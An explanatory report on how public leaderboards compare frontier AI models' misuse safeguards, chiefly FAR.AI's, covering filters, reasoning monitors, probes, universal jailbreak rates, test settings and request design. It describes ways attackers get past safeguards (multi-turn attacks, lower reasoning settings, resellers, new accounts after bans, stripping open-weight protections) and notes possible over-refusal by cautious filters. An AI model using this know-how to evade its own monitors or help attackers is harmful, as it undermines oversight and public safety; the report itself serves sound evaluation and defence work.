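# Comparing the Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Models on a Public Leaderboard

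## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the first public comparisons

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A model that can help a student with organic chemistry can in principle also help someone make a chemical weapon, and one that can repair software can also help someone break into it. Companies that sell access to these models therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. To produce a safeguard leaderboard, an outside organisation attacks several companies' safeguards in the same way and publishes a ranking of how well they resist the attacks.

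FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, published one such table, the AI Security Leaderboard, on 29 July 2026. Hundreds of attacks succeeded against two of the four flagship models it tested, and none succeeded against the other two. Whether this means the latter two have stronger safeguards depends on many decisions about testing, and understanding those decisions requires knowing what the testers were attacking.

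### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it through a chat page or an API, which lets software send requests directly. The developer can therefore inspect every request and answer. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produced) and remove the protections. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, that his team tests every frontier open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models out of the leaderboard's first version while it works out a fair standard for them.

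*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A well-defended hosted system has several, which a request meets in roughly this order. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to tell harmful text from harmless, scans the request and ideally the earlier conversation too, since a harmful purpose may emerge only over several turns. The request then reaches the main model, which has had refusal training to make it decline harmful requests or give only the safe part of an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and a monitor can scan that text for signs that a harmful answer is coming. A second kind of monitor, called a probe, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers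 it computes while producing each word, and flags patterns that accompanied harmful output in earlier examples. An output filter scans the reply itself. The system also has account checks, which control who may open an account and include a slower review of each account's requests.

Some layers are stronger than others. If Gleave could have only one, he would pick the reasoning monitor, because even when his team gets a model to comply, the harmful aim usually still shows in its written reasoning. He thinks account bans are weak for now because a banned user can return under another account. Attackers can often get around filters that work on text alone, and FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to treat these filters as one component among several.

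The case for several layers is partly arithmetic. If three hypothetical layers each missed one harmful exchange in ten, and their misses were independent, only one exchange in a thousand would get past all three. Real misses are not independent. Gleave points out that probes make the defences less independent, because several of them may rely on the same activations, and an input that gets past one may get past the rest. Attackers also search for inputs that every layer misses, rather than sending inputs at random.

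A jailbreak is an input designed to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Someone trying to build a weapon has many questions, so testers care most about universal jailbreaks, which a person can reuse across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information through a process that takes many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI's full test has 72 harmful requests per domain, and it counts a jailbreak as universal if it obtains real help on at least 75% of them, or 54 (own arithmetic). This threshold is a convention, and a jailbreak that worked on only half the requests could still help an attacker who needed answers to those requests.

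### Why developers' own reports do not compare

For some years, the strength of these layers mattered little because companies maintained that their models could not give dangerous help in the first place. By shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, that had changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog from that time, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards kept the risk down. Their safety claims now depended on these safeguards, which they described in very different detail. Anthropic and OpenAI published an outline of their filters and some evidence of robustness, while Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing. xAI said that it had deployed "filters", without explaining what they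 were, and that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. The blog's author doubted the claim because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, but granted that xAI might have deliberately limited what its safeguards covered. Outsiders could not compare the 1% with another company's figure because xAI had used its own requests, jailbreak and scoring.

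The companies also guard against different dangers, so two of them can each call their safeguards sufficient and mean different things. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve promise safeguards on deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, and each company words its own. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns help to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's concerns the extra harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft grades help to trained experts separately from help to people of moderate skill.

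Developers that publish comparisons usually compare a model with its own predecessor. OpenAI, for instance, describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can see from this which direction OpenAI is moving in, but not how Astra compares with a Claude or Gemini model. Such comparisons can also overstate progress, depending on which results the developer picks. Timm and colleagues tested two successive versions of Grok with attacks chosen by an expert. In biology, they found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, which could have been reported alone as a clear improvement, but in the other four domains they found as many or more on the newer model.

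The lack of a common standard is an old complaint. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford noted in *HELM Safety* that developers of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Outside testing did little to fill this gap, because the British institute had just reported results for five models without naming them. The Stanford group ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks, which covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score.

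HELM Safety had an obvious weakness as a test of misuse safeguards because a model's overall score combined its answers to questions about social bias with its refusals of dangerous requests. But it included a side experiment that is directly relevant to the later leaderboards. The experiment compared nine models' scores on plain harmful requests with their scores after an automated method had rewritten the requests as attacks. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, and the order changed. GPT-4 Turbo went from third to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second (own ranking of the published scores). A model's score on plain requests is thus a poor guide to how well it resists attacks, so a ranking based on plain requests cannot replace one based on attacks.

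Two years later, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, still found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard and its Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's answer was to build one set of attacks and run it against everyone. Its researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fully specified attacks, which they call variants. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random; an experienced attacker on the staff composed the other 500. All were fixed attacks, written in advance and not revised in the light of the target's answers. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues report these results for the four flagship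 models:

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |

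A variant enters these counts if it is universal in at least one of the five domains, and 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 met that standard (own arithmetic). The cost figures for the top two models are lower bounds because the search found nothing, so the true costs are probably higher. FAR.AI describes the spread as "over a hundredfold", which fits Grok 4.5, since the leaders' costs are at least 240 times as high. They are at least 50 times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's (own arithmetic).

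Timm and colleagues attribute the leaders' strength to time and investment. Anthropic deployed a layered system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent two months later, so both had more than a year to find and fix weaknesses. The weaker models' results fit this explanation. Gleave observes that Gemini and Grok hold up notably better in biology, where the whole industry began, than in the chemical, nuclear and explosive domains. If he is right, Google and xAI knew how to harden a domain but had not yet hardened the others.

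Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, under which no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the listed kinds should reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The bar is deliberately low. According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against in their products.

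Failing the standard is therefore much more informative than passing it. A single universal jailbreak proves that a model is vulnerable, and the two models that withstood the same 1,500 attacks are evidence that better engineering would have stopped it. (This assumes that the requests were truly harmful and that the scoring was sound.) A pass covers only a small sample of the possible attacks, because the listed techniques combine into more than 100 million variants. If a test of 1,000 random variants finds no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of all variants could still work, at the usual 95% confidence. That would be some 300,000 attacks (own arithmetic). The standard also does not yet include adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises repeatedly based on the target's answers. Timm and colleagues consider these especially effective against the most robust models.

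Other testers have had similar experiences. In a talk after GPT-5's release, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it attacked, although the work had become significantly harder. On the podcast, Gleave estimated that jailbreaking the current Anthropic and OpenAI systems would take a determined expert weeks. FAR.AI states that meeting its standard does not certify a model as secure. Kaiyom and colleagues had similarly said that HELM Safety could identify unsafe models but could not show that any model was safe.

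The July results also reflect a single point in time. FAR.AI has promised updates as new models appear, and the companies have kept releasing them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, from late 2026, already lists results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7.

### Other boards, and the choices they share

The Cognitive Revolution bills FAR.AI's leaderboard as the first systematic head-to-head test of the safeguards that developers ship. That is true only if the claim is limited to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains, because several organisations were already publishing other comparisons. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, ranks models by a risk score and, according to Scale Labs, also reports how often each model refuses benign requests. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from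 MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmarks, added a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The networking company Cisco keeps a rolling leaderboard, described in *proprietary problems* (2026). The security firm F5 updates its scores monthly in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). PRISM Eval, a French company, measures how much effort an automated attacker needs to succeed.

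Two more leaderboards appeared in late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the probability that a single attempt breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards, and covers 54 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models higher both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type.

These boards measure different things, so a model may rank differently on each. Whoever builds one must first decide which version of each system to attack and under what settings, since the same model may behave differently with more time to reason. They must then choose the harmful requests and decide whether to check that legitimate ones still get through. Artificial Analysis point out that without this check, a model that refused everything would take first place. A person or program has to judge when an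 answer amounts to real help. The attacker needs a budget of money, queries, time, skill and access, which should be the same for every developer. The builders must convert that effort into dollars if the board quotes prices. If it ranks models, they must decide how often to repeat the test and how large a gap has to be before it reflects more than chance. Before publishing, the testers have to choose what to tell the developers whose systems they broke, and how long to give them for repairs. The hardest judgement is what a rank implies about harm outside the test, where a person refused by one model can try another.

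## Which version of each system is tested, and under what settings

A name such as Claude Fable 5 covers several systems that a tester could attack, because a developer usually sells one model through more than one route, at several levels of reasoning, and to customers with different permissions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as ways to reach the model, and the filters may differ between them. A leaderboard score therefore applies to one version, reached through one route under particular settings, in the week of the test.

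### The model alone or the whole service

A tester can attack the bare model, with as few added safeguards as possible, or the deployed system, with all the filters and monitors that a paying customer encounters. Testing the bare model mainly measures refusal training. This is useful to companies that want to build a product on the model and add their own filters, because they need to know how much protection the model itself provides. Testing the deployed system measures whether any part of it stops a harmful answer, which is closer to what an attacker faces.

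The ranking of two developers can reverse depending on whether the leaderboard tests bare models or deployed systems. Suppose one developer's model resists 90% of attacks and has no filters, while a rival's model resists only 50% but has filters that catch 90% of the resulting harmful answers. The first developer's system gives harmful help in 10% of attacks under either test. The rival's does so in 50% of attacks when the model is tested alone, but in only 5% when the filters are included. Bare-model tests therefore favour developers who put their effort into training, while those who built good filters do better when deployed systems are tested.

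Cisco's board tests models without added protections. In the post that launched it, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley call this a fair baseline across providers, to which companies should add their own protections. They acknowledge that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off, so a score may reflect both the model and its provider's protections. This is a serious problem for the method because if one developer's filters are always on and another's are optional, the board compares a model plus a filter with a model alone. Outsiders usually cannot fix this, because only the developer can remove the external safeguards. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on The Cognitive Revolution that his team has sometimes had access to models without external safeguards, but a public board cannot count on every company to grant that access.

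### How much one setting can matter

Cisco published its study of 15 proprietary models on 27 May 2026. It sent each model 2,006 single-turn attacks, consisting of one prompt and one answer. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group, in which the attacker could respond to what the model had said. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
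| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

(The single-turn figures for the two Amazon models are own arithmetic, from the multi-turn rates and the gaps that Cisco reports.)

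Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn attack success rate. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, although about a third of single prompts succeeded against it. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models. Part of that gap may come from the attacks, which were not the same in the two tests, so it is safer to compare models within a column. The order of the models differs between the columns, so a leaderboard that tests only single messages would rank them differently from one that tests conversations.

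The two Grok rows show one model under two settings. With reasoning switched on, the multi-turn success rate was 44.83 points lower. That difference is larger than the 35.58 points between Grok with reasoning on and the best of the 15 models (own arithmetic). Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points even if each conversation counts as only one trial, or about 97 per model (own arithmetic). But this is a single comparison on one developer's model, and Cisco's prompts covered hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as well as violence, so the effect on requests about weapons could be larger or smaller. Cisco concludes that providers should publish how such settings affect safety, including temperature, which controls how random the output is, and any choice of filter strength.

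### Identical settings or each system's own

Developers define their settings differently, so giving every system the same settings may not make the comparison fair. "High" is the top reasoning level for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but only the second highest for GPT-5.5. The second-highest level for Claude Opus 4.8 is called "xhigh". Two models both set to "high" may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning. Where settings are equivalent, using the same value helps separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the configuration, but the chosen value can still favour some developers. For example, testing with reasoning off would penalise a developer that relies on a monitor to read the model's reasoning.

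The alternative is to test each system with the developer's default settings. This measures what an ordinary customer gets and rewards developers who ship safe defaults. But an attacker can change any setting the API exposes, and will choose a less protected one as long as the model is still capable enough to be useful. The most relevant configuration for a security ranking is therefore the least protected one that a customer can select. Finding it means repeating the test at several settings, which multiplies the cost.

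F5 takes an easier step and includes the reasoning level in some entries' names, such as "Grok 4.7 High" and "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort". This helps only if every edition does it. According to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), Grok 4.5 entered the leaderboard in August in last place. In a later edition, Grok 4.7 High is in third place. The August entry's name doesn't include a reasoning level, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from the new version and how much from the setting.

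### FAR.AI's settings

FAR.AI tested deployed systems through each developer's own API. Its testers sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with follow-up messages written in advance, and scored the text that came back. They gave the models no tools and did not run them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. The other settings varied. The output limit caps the length of a response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Timm and colleagues list these conditions, including those for three older models that they also tested:

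| Model | Week of test (2026) | Reasoning level | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | medium in first screening, then high | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | medium in first screening, then high | 128,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | high (its highest) | 30,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | high (its highest) | 8,192 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29 June | high (its highest) | 8,192 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 June | xhigh (its second highest) | 8,192 |
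| GPT-5.5 | 29 June | high (its second highest) | 8,192 |

The four flagship models faced the same attacks but did not all run under the same settings, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as tested "under identical conditions". Timm and colleagues acknowledge the differences and argue that they do not affect the comparison.

Their argument about reasoning levels is good. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to detect the attempt and a monitor has more text to check. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went through the first screening at medium reasoning, while Gemini and Grok ran at their highest level throughout. The two leaders therefore ranked higher despite a disadvantage in settings. Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast supports the assumption that more reasoning helps the defence.

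The same argument gives less support to the leaders' scores of zero. Any attack that passed the first screening would have had to succeed again at the high reasoning setting before it counted. A jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 only at medium would have been excluded, although an attacker could leave the setting at medium. FAR.AI did not test the leaders below medium. Timm and colleagues call a high reasoning level "a conservative choice", which is true for their claim that Gemini and Grok are weak, but the conservative choice for a claim that a system is strong would be the weakest setting on offer.

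Truncation from the output limits cannot plausibly explain why random search found far fewer universal jailbreaks on Gemini than on Grok 4.5. A low limit could make Gemini look safer than it is by cutting off an answer before the harmful detail, but Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and even then only a small part of the answer was missing. At that rate, the limit would have shortened fewer than 40 of the 40,000 answers that the random attacks got from Gemini in the first screening (own arithmetic). An attack strong enough to be universal would usually survive the loss of one answer, since it needed only four successes in eight to advance.

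The difference in test dates is harder to dismiss, because FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three flagships, and a developer can change its outer filters in that time without changing the model's name. Gleave says some developers now run rapid-response programmes, because retraining a filter is much cheaper than retraining the main model.

The best evidence for FAR.AI's claim comes from the older models. In the week of 29 June, it tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 with the same output limit, each at its highest or second-highest reasoning level from the start. It found universal jailbreaks on Gemini and Grok but none on the Claude and GPT models. This comparison came much closer to identical conditions and produced the same split, so the settings are very unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of developers. The order of Gemini 3.1 Pro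 and Grok 4.5 is somewhat less certain, since it depends on tests from different weeks with different limits. F5's August results, from its own attacks, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

The cyber results are limited because the models are tested without tools. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can do harm with text alone, but much of the danger in cyber comes from what a model does on other people's computers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI says that it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for this reason. A chat-only test does not test protections on actions. F5 scores agent scenarios separately from the model itself, so a good chat result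 is not treated as evidence about agents. Because Astra has new protections, FAR.AI's July result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not carry over to it.

### Requests blocked before the model answered

FAR.AI also sent each of its harmful requests ten times with no attack applied and recorded how often the API rejected them before the model generated anything. In each cell below, the first figure is for technical requests with no stated motive, and the second is for requests that state a harmful aim.

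| Domain | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% / 100% | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 38.9% / 38.9% |
| Biological | 100% / 100% | 80.6% / 100% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 83.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% / 100% | 19.9% / 2.8% | 0% / 0% | 2.8% / 8.3% |
| Explosive | 100% / 100% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
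| Cyber | 100% / 100% | 80.6% / 94.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Where the API let requests through, the model's own refusals or some later layer stopped nearly all of them, so a low figure does not mean that the model answered. Of the 360 requests, Claude Fable 5 gave real help on none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and Grok 4.5 on 15 (own totals), even though one success in ten tries was enough to count.

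According to the figures, Anthropic blocks requests before they reach the model in all five domains. OpenAI does this for most biological and cyber requests, and in the other domains it relies on the model and the layers after it. Google DeepMind also checks requests before they reach the model, but this check matters only in biology. SpaceXAI has such a check in biology, and its system also blocks about two in five chemical requests.

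These figures partly match the jailbreak results. Biology is the only domain in which Gemini and Grok 4.5 both block most requests at the entrance, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. But entrance blocking alone does not determine whether a model is secure. GPT-5.6 Sol blocks almost no chemical requests at the entrance, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemical jailbreak on it, so a later layer must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5 blocks more than a third of chemical requests at the entrance, but random search still found universal jailbreaks in that domain, perhaps because a filter that catches a plain request can miss the same request in disguise.

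Claude Fable 5's perfect score could reflect a very accurate filter or a very cautious one that also turns away legitimate users. We can't tell which from this table because it contains only harmful requests. A deployed-system test may also reveal little about the underlying model. If the filter stopped most of the attacks as well, FAR.AI's result is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would behave once someone got past the filter. A bare-model test could measure that, but only with Anthropic's help.

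### Rerouted requests and restricted tiers

Some systems pass certain requests to a weaker model instead of answering or refusing them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus, a less capable Claude model. A leaderboard needs a rule for scoring such replies. Counting every rerouted request as a refusal would give the system too much credit, because the weaker model might still give harmful help. Leaving these requests out would hide a deliberate safeguard. The most sensible approach is to score the text that comes back, since that is what the attacker receives, and to record which model wrote it, because help from a weaker model may be less useful.

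Testers can record which model answered only if the developer discloses the switch. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said that Anthropic had at one point silently downgraded users but later stopped. When a system switches models silently, testers may attribute one model's refusals or failures to another.

Access tiers raise a similar problem. Gleave expects developers to refuse broadly in areas that earn them little money, and to serve the few people who need such help through trusted-access programmes for vetted users. Customers of the same model would then face different safeguards. A public board normally tests the tier that anyone can join, so its score does not apply to an attacker who steals a vetted account or lies to get one. A developer with a strict public tier and a loose restricted one will also rank above a developer who gives everyone the same moderate protection, even if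 the loose tier is easier to misuse. A board cannot test a restricted tier without the developer's permission, but it can state which tier it tested and whether others exist.

### Account bans and resellers

FAR.AI's testers scored each reply on its own, whereas a developer may close an account only after a slower review. Gleave says that some of the universal jailbreaks his team finds would work, but that this review would catch the user. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard, and a criminal who sent even a small share of these from an ordinary account might be banned. A developer who enforces bans well therefore gets no credit for it in a test that ignores them.

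At present this probably makes little difference to the ranking, because bans are cheap to evade. Anthropic does not allow people in China to open Claude accounts, yet Gleave says that everyone he knows there has one, through marketplaces that resell access. He suggests requiring users to pay a minimum deposit, perhaps $500, before they can use the latest model. An attacker who lost one account while searching for a $58 jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and then opened another, would have to pay two deposits, or $1,000 in total. If some developers required deposits and others did not, a leaderboard that didn't account for this would leave out one of the larger differences between them.

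Resellers also make account checks harder for developers. Services such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single API. FAR.AI runs much of its research through OpenRouter, and Gleave doubts that the developers know who is behind the requests. Developers then lack the account history that could help them tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Gleave proposes that resellers pass on a stable identifier for each user, which need not reveal the user's name. Until they do, a leaderboard that tests through a reseller may face weaker account checks than one that goes directly to the developer, as FAR.AI's did.

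A board could test enforcement by opening ordinary accounts without warning the developer and recording how many requests the accounts send before the developer bans them. A ban might end the main test early, so the board would do better to test enforcement separately and publish a separate figure for it.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no single deployed system to test, because whoever downloads it decides what other software to run with it. F5 ranks such models beside proprietary ones, which can mislead readers. In its August table, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 93.18 for security, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 92.37. The Qwen score applies only to the model as released. Anyone with the weights can alter them or interfere with how the model generates text, which a customer of OpenAI's API cannot do.

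FAR.AI avoided this problem by leaving open-weight models out of its first edition, but that omits systems attackers can use. Gleave wants a different standard for these models because they are open to more kinds of attack and because a failure may matter less, since they tend to be less capable. He also points out that altering the weights takes some skill and equipment. His team usually needs at least a few weeks to prepare a new model for further training. But prompts alone break these models so quickly that most attackers would not need to alter anything. Gleave has promised an open-weight section in version 1.1. A separate table would suit these models best, with one result for each model as released and another for the same model after the tester has changed its weights.

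### Conditions that every board should publish

Two boards can rank the same models differently without either being wrong. Readers can work out why only if each board publishes at least these conditions:

- The exact version of each model, and the dates of the first and last requests.
- The route to the model, whether the developer's API, a chat product, a cloud provider or a reseller.
- Which filters and monitors were active, and which of them the testers could not switch off.
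- The reasoning level at each stage of the test, and where it stands among the levels on offer.
- The output limit, the temperature and the share of answers cut short.
- Whether the model had tools or standing instructions, and how many turns each conversation could last.
- The access tier, whether the developer knew about the account or exempted it from enforcement, and any warnings or bans.
- How the testers scored blocked and rerouted requests, and how often each occurred.
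- For open-weight models, whether the testers changed the weights or the way the model generates text.

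## Which harmful requests are used, and the check on refused legitimate ones

A safeguard test can reveal failures only on the subjects its requests cover. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's benchmark, covers weapons, terrorism, fraud and organised crime. It omits cyberattacks, partly because Knight and colleagues saw no objective way to grade the answers. FAR.AI's leaderboard includes cyberattacks but not fraud. A developer with strong cyber safeguards and weak fraud safeguards would therefore look better on FAR.AI's board than on Scale's, even if both used the same attack methods.

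The choice of requests also matters within a domain. FAR.AI spread its 36 technical chemical requests evenly over six topics. Only one topic is explicitly about chemical warfare agents, while others include corrosive substances, volatile organic compounds and toxic industrial chemicals. A jailbreak could fail on all six technical requests about warfare agents and still reach the 54 successes out of 72 that make it universal (own arithmetic). So a chemical jailbreak that FAR.AI counts as universal works on most of the requests about dangerous chemistry but may not help anyone build a chemical weapon.

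### FAR.AI's two sets of requests

Timm and colleagues built two sets of 180 requests, each with 36 per domain. The technical set, called DeepHarm, contains requests for specific procedures or designs that have little use except to cause harm, and these requests give no motive. The stated-intent set, called Propensity, contains less technical questions whose wording makes the harmful aim plain. A system might refuse the stated-intent requests just because of their hostile wording, yet fail to recognise dangerous knowledge requested in neutral language. The technical requests test for that, but because they give no motive, a legitimate scientist might ask some of them.

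To write the technical set, the researchers described six topics in each domain and gave two example requests for each topic. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, then wrote 15 candidates per topic, or 450 in all (own arithmetic). The same model revised them in up to three rounds, removing stated motives, filler and wording that suggested an innocent use. The researchers wanted requests that were very probably malicious, not the most catastrophic ones. Safeguards may catch extreme requests more easily, and a set of only those would miss much of what attackers want help with.

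Three other open-weight models then rated each candidate for technical soundness and focus on misuse. Proprietary models often refused to do this. The researchers settled disagreements by hand and chose six requests per topic. Two of the three rating models came from Google and OpenAI, whose products the leaderboard ranks, so the set may lean slightly towards requests that these companies' models recognise as harmful. Any advantage this gave Google was small, because random search still found universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains.

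Two outside experts then rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, whether an answer would do harm beyond ordinary dual use (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications), and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The last criterion rules out requests that are harmful only because of the motive they mention, since an attacker could delete the motive. When a request fell short, the researchers revised it on the experts' advice.

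The stated-intent set took less work. The researchers started from chemical, biological and cyber requests that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2025, and kept those labelled most unsafe. The DeepSeek model picked 40 varied requests from each domain and wrote similar ones for the other two domains. The researchers then used DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Mini to find and replace duplicates and requests that made no technical sense. No outside expert rated this set, because the researchers considered its harmfulness obvious. That is a reasonable basis for skipping harmfulness ratings, but it means no specialist checked whether the requests were technically sound.

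FAR.AI pools the two sets of requests when it decides whether a jailbreak is universal, so an attack that worked on all 36 technical requests in a domain would still have to work on 18 of the 36 that state a harmful aim (own arithmetic). Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team saw no sign that the stated-intent requests were much harder to jailbreak. His charitable explanation is that developers see little point in training against stated intent when an attacker can rephrase. He doesn't fully accept this, because someone who works with a model on a long project will find it hard to hide their purpose throughout.

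### Disputed requests in chemistry and explosives

The experts largely agreed about the biological, nuclear and cyber requests. They differed more on the soundness and harmfulness of the chemistry and explosives requests, although in most cases both experts gave at least a medium rating. They pointed out that a request with no stated motive is easier to read innocently in these fields, where the same materials and procedures often have industrial, educational or safety uses.

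Gleave describes the same difficulty from the developer's side. International conventions list chemical weapons agents openly, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, and much of that is ordinary industrial chemistry. Biology has clearer boundaries. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has published a scheme that sorts biological knowledge into three categories: suitable for everyone, suitable for trusted users, and never to be given out by a model.

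The ambiguity could distort the chemical results somewhat. If 12 of the 36 technical chemical requests were really harmless and every attack got answers to them, an attack would need only 42 of the remaining 60 requests to count as universal. That would lower the effective threshold from 75% to 70% (own arithmetic) and turn a few near misses into universal jailbreaks. But random search also found universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in the nuclear and cyber domains, where the experts agreed, so the finding that these two systems are weak does not depend on the disputed requests.

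In one of two further checks, Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any attack. The four flagship systems gave real help in only 17 cases, all from the technical set. Grok 4.5 accounted for 15 of these, of which seven were nuclear or radiological, four concerned explosives, three were cyber and one was biological. No system helped with any chemical request, although the experts had found these among the most ambiguous.

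For the other check, the researchers asked each model only to classify every request as harmful or harmless. Only one of the 1,440 classifications (own arithmetic) was "harmless", given by Grok 4.5 to an explosives request. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted a blocked or refused attempt as a "harmful" rating. Anthropic's API had blocked all of these requests in the earlier check, so Claude Fable 5's perfect record may reflect its filter and not the model's judgement. The check also contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored perfectly. Gemini's record is more informative, because its API blocked almost nothing outside biology and the model probably did most of the classifying itself.

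These checks can't settle the experts' disagreement, because if a chemical request has legitimate uses, four systems that refuse it may all be too cautious. But the checks do show that the attacks had something to overcome, since none of the four systems gave real help on at least 343 of the 360 requests when asked plainly (own arithmetic).

### When developers' policies differ

Developers disagree about which answers are worth preventing. Gleave says that FAR.AI sometimes reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak and hears from one developer that it is "not on our roadmap", while another gives the same kind of output top priority. The two developers' priorities may be reversed for a different finding.

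A leaderboard can score each system against its own developer's policy or against a common one. Using each developer's policy shows whether companies keep their promises, and does not penalize them for deliberate decisions about what to allow. But it rewards companies for promising little. A developer that promised only to block help with nerve agents, and always did, would outrank one that promised to block all weapons chemistry and failed once. The scores would also not be comparable, because they would cover different requests. A common policy avoids both problems, but it lets the leaderboard's builders decide what every model should refuse. A company that had decided, after careful thought, to help with some dual-use chemistry would lose points for it.

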